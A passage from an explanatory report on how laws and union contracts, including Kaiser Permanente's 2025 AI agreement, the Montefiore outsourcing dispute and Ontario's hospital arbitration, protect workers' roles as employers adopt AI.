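In trucking, by contrast, the law never secured the role. Newsom's two vetoes kept California from requiring a human operator, and Texas allowed driverless trucks without one. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, began commercial trips in Texas in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. No law required the observer, and the manufacturer can withdraw its request whenever it is satisfied.

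California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. Even if AI halves nurses' paperwork, hospitals can't go below that ratio unless the state changes it. The Writers Guild's minimum of two writers besides the head writer works the same way. Because these rules set a minimum number of people, they cost employers more than a rule that only requires human review, and employers fight them harder.

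### The Kaiser agreement

Unions can negotiate protections that legislators won't pass. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, reached an agreement on AI in August 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks, which lasted more than 150 hours and involved 17 representatives from each side, and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*.

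Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions disagreed about the word "override". Managers pointed out that licensed professionals can already depart from the software's recommendations, because the law makes them responsible for clinical decisions. The unions wanted to protect the judgement of their unlicensed members too. The final text, *AI and Technology* (2025), says AI is to support both "clinical judgment" and "professional practice", the second phrase being meant to cover unlicensed staff. People are to evaluate what AI produces and can step in "as appropriate", but the text doesn't include a right to override or specify when a person has to evaluate anything.

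Workers gained more say in Kaiser's AI projects. A task force of five union and five management members will discuss projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will suggest problems that AI might solve. The unions wanted workers involved from the moment someone defines the problem. Managers replied that this would slow decisions down, and one warned that a promise to involve workers at "inception" would lead to grievances because it would be so hard to define. The agreement provides for employee input into the life of a technology, which "may include" everything from identifying the problem to evaluating the result.

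Kaiser can reject the task force's recommendations. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, but managers said this might not be feasible because so many parts of the organisation buy their own. That is a serious practical weakness, since workers can't influence a system they don't know about.

The task force will identify what staff need to learn, but other departments will write the training plans. Kaiser and the unions already run a training fund, which some negotiators thought was too slow for people whose jobs AI might displace.

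Job security at Kaiser comes from an older contract, the Employment and Income Security Agreement, which Kaiser and its unions negotiated soon after they formed a partnership in 1997. It protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. According to Kochan and colleagues, it was especially useful when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. The new AI text refers to the agreement but doesn't add to it. The negotiators said little about layoffs, probably because the agreement already covered them. So the strongest protection for jobs at Kaiser isn't specific to AI and doesn't require a human in the loop.

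Enforcement is weak. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but only "per local practice", and disputes about this go through local contracts instead of the national procedure. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's statement of values doesn't establish clear, enforceable guardrails, though their overall view is much more favorable and they call the agreement a landmark. Their study isn't fully independent, because Kochan had presented a framework for involving workers to both sides before the talks, and the negotiators drew on it. The study also covers how the two sides reached the agreement, but it was done too early to show any effect on jobs.

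A dispute about pay nearly ended the agreement. The old contract expired on 30 September 2025, the Alliance's unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck for four weeks in early 2026. In February, Kaiser announced that it would stop bargaining nationally and deal with each local union separately. The AI terms survived because the parties attached them to every local contract in March. But the national task force depends on a national partnership, and the two sides still had to agree how to "reconstitute" it.

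### Bans on layoffs

A ban on layoffs protects current employees but doesn't stop an employer from eliminating their posts when they leave. Suppose a school district employs 200 clerical and support staff and promises its union that AI will never cause a layoff. If 10% of the remaining staff leave each year and the district replaces none of them, 118 are left after five years. The district has eliminated 82 jobs without breaking its promise. Passive automation at Yale would work this way, if the union there is right about it.

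The district could also deny that AI caused the layoffs. A school that loses pupils or funding has another reason to cut staff, and the union would have to show that the district would have kept those staff without the software. A ban on all layoffs avoids this argument, but an employer will want much more in return because it couldn't lay people off in a downturn.

To stop attrition, the district would also have to promise a staffing level, such as one assistant in every classroom. It would then have to replace any assistant who left. The union could combine this clause, which preserves the jobs for future assistants, with the first, which protects the current ones.

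A New York law signed in December 2024 goes somewhat beyond a ban on layoffs by protecting state employees from losing hours or duties because of AI. An agency has less to gain from automation if it can't take work away from the people who do it now, but the law protects current employees more clearly than it protects their posts after they retire.

### When the work goes to a contractor

An employer can also move the work to another company. Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, won AI protections after a strike in early 2026. On 28 May the hospital sent a letter eliminating 12 nursing posts from 12 July, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). The nurses in those posts checked that insurers would pay for patients' treatment. Their union blamed a contract with Datavant, an outside company. It filed a grievance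 arguing that Montefiore should have met with the union to discuss ways of avoiding the effects before issuing the layoff notice.

A Montefiore spokesperson called the technology a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", so the dispute depends partly on whether the protections cover this kind of software. A clause against contracting out would have been simpler to apply, because the union would only have to show that another person, an AI system or both were doing its members' work.

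In its bargaining guide, the Canadian Union of Public Employees warns that no single AI clause can protect workers and suggests using bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing union members' work to AI (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

Deutsche Telekom agreed in 2010 that automation should first reduce its use of subcontractors, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. That gave its own employees some security and a reason to cooperate with efforts to raise efficiency. The subcontractors' workers, who had no part in the deal, would be the first to lose work. Klarna's contractors were in a similar position when its assistant took over most of the chats.

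### The Ontario ruling

Unions don't always get an AI clause even when they ask for little. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. Because Ontario's hospital workers are legally barred from striking, a board of arbitrators sets the terms of a new contract if the two sides can't agree. The board rejected the union's proposal in an award dated 17 August 2026, which covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

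The board found that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. This was only a partial defeat for the union, which could quote the finding if a hospital later claimed that the article did not cover AI. But the board was setting the terms of a contract and did not decide whether any hospital had broken one, so a union would have to file a grievance to learn how much protection the article gives. The ruling also suggests that unions elsewhere should check what their contracts already cover, since many have had technology clauses for decades.

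### What union members notice

A contract clause is of little use if the workers it covers don't know about it. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 about tools that monitor workers or help manage them, such as cameras, keystroke trackers and scheduling software. The survey didn't cover layoffs or human review of AI decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether contracts keep people in the loop.

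About 38% of union members reported at least one contract term on such tools, and 42% didn't know whether they had any. The most common term was advance notice, reported by 23%. Coverage ranged from 54.5% of members in the Service Employees International Union to 17.4% in the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* (2026). Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a term.

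Among members, 49% said they understood how the tools affected their jobs, but only 38% felt they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. About a quarter said they understood the tools but had no meaningful input.

Members who reported contract terms on notice, explanations, access to data or the right to correct it were more likely to feel that they had a say. There was no such link for limits on what data employers may collect or, more surprisingly, for the right to dispute a decision. One possible reason is that workers can dispute a decision only after the employer has made it, while notice lets them object earlier. But these are correlations. A union strong enough to win a notice clause may give its members influence in other ways, and members who follow technology closely may be more likely to know their contract and to speak up.

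Hertel-Fernandez also found that 51% of members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier reported such a term, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. If members' memories are accurate, the surge of interest in AI had not yet led to such terms in most contracts by early 2025.

### Attrition, outsourcing and expiry

How well a protection lasts depends on what it attaches to:

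| What the rule protects | Example | If workers leave | If the employer outsources the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | Illinois's nursing bill | Someone must still do it, but fewer people may be enough | Holds if the law also binds the contractor |
| A job | Two-person train crews | Holds, because the employer must fill the post | A law can bind the contractor; a union contract usually needs a ban on contracting out |
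| A person's employment | Kaiser's income security agreement | Lapses with each departure | The person may keep a job, but the work can go |
| A say in decisions | Kaiser's task force | Continues, but doesn't fill the post | Depends on whether the employer must consult before it signs the contract |

Protecting the job itself holds up best, but only while the employer needs the train, flight or ward the protection is tied to. Protecting a person's employment may matter more to someone five years from retirement, who cares less about whether the employer hires a successor. Younger workers and people not yet hired have more to gain from protecting the job.

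Union contracts also expire, while laws stay in force unless legislators repeal them or set an end date. In the United States, a private employer must generally keep most existing terms after a contract expires, until the two sides agree on new ones or reach a deadlock. But the union usually can't take new disputes to an arbitrator during that time, so its members may keep a right that is hard to enforce. Whether the clause stays in the next contract can then depend on a strike.

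Expiry can also help a union, because it lets the union bargain again when AI may have changed a great deal since the last contract. A law that names today's tasks may be out of date in five years, and the union would have to persuade a legislature to amend it. The Ontario hospitals' new contract runs only until 31 March 2027, so the union can soon ask for its notice clause again.
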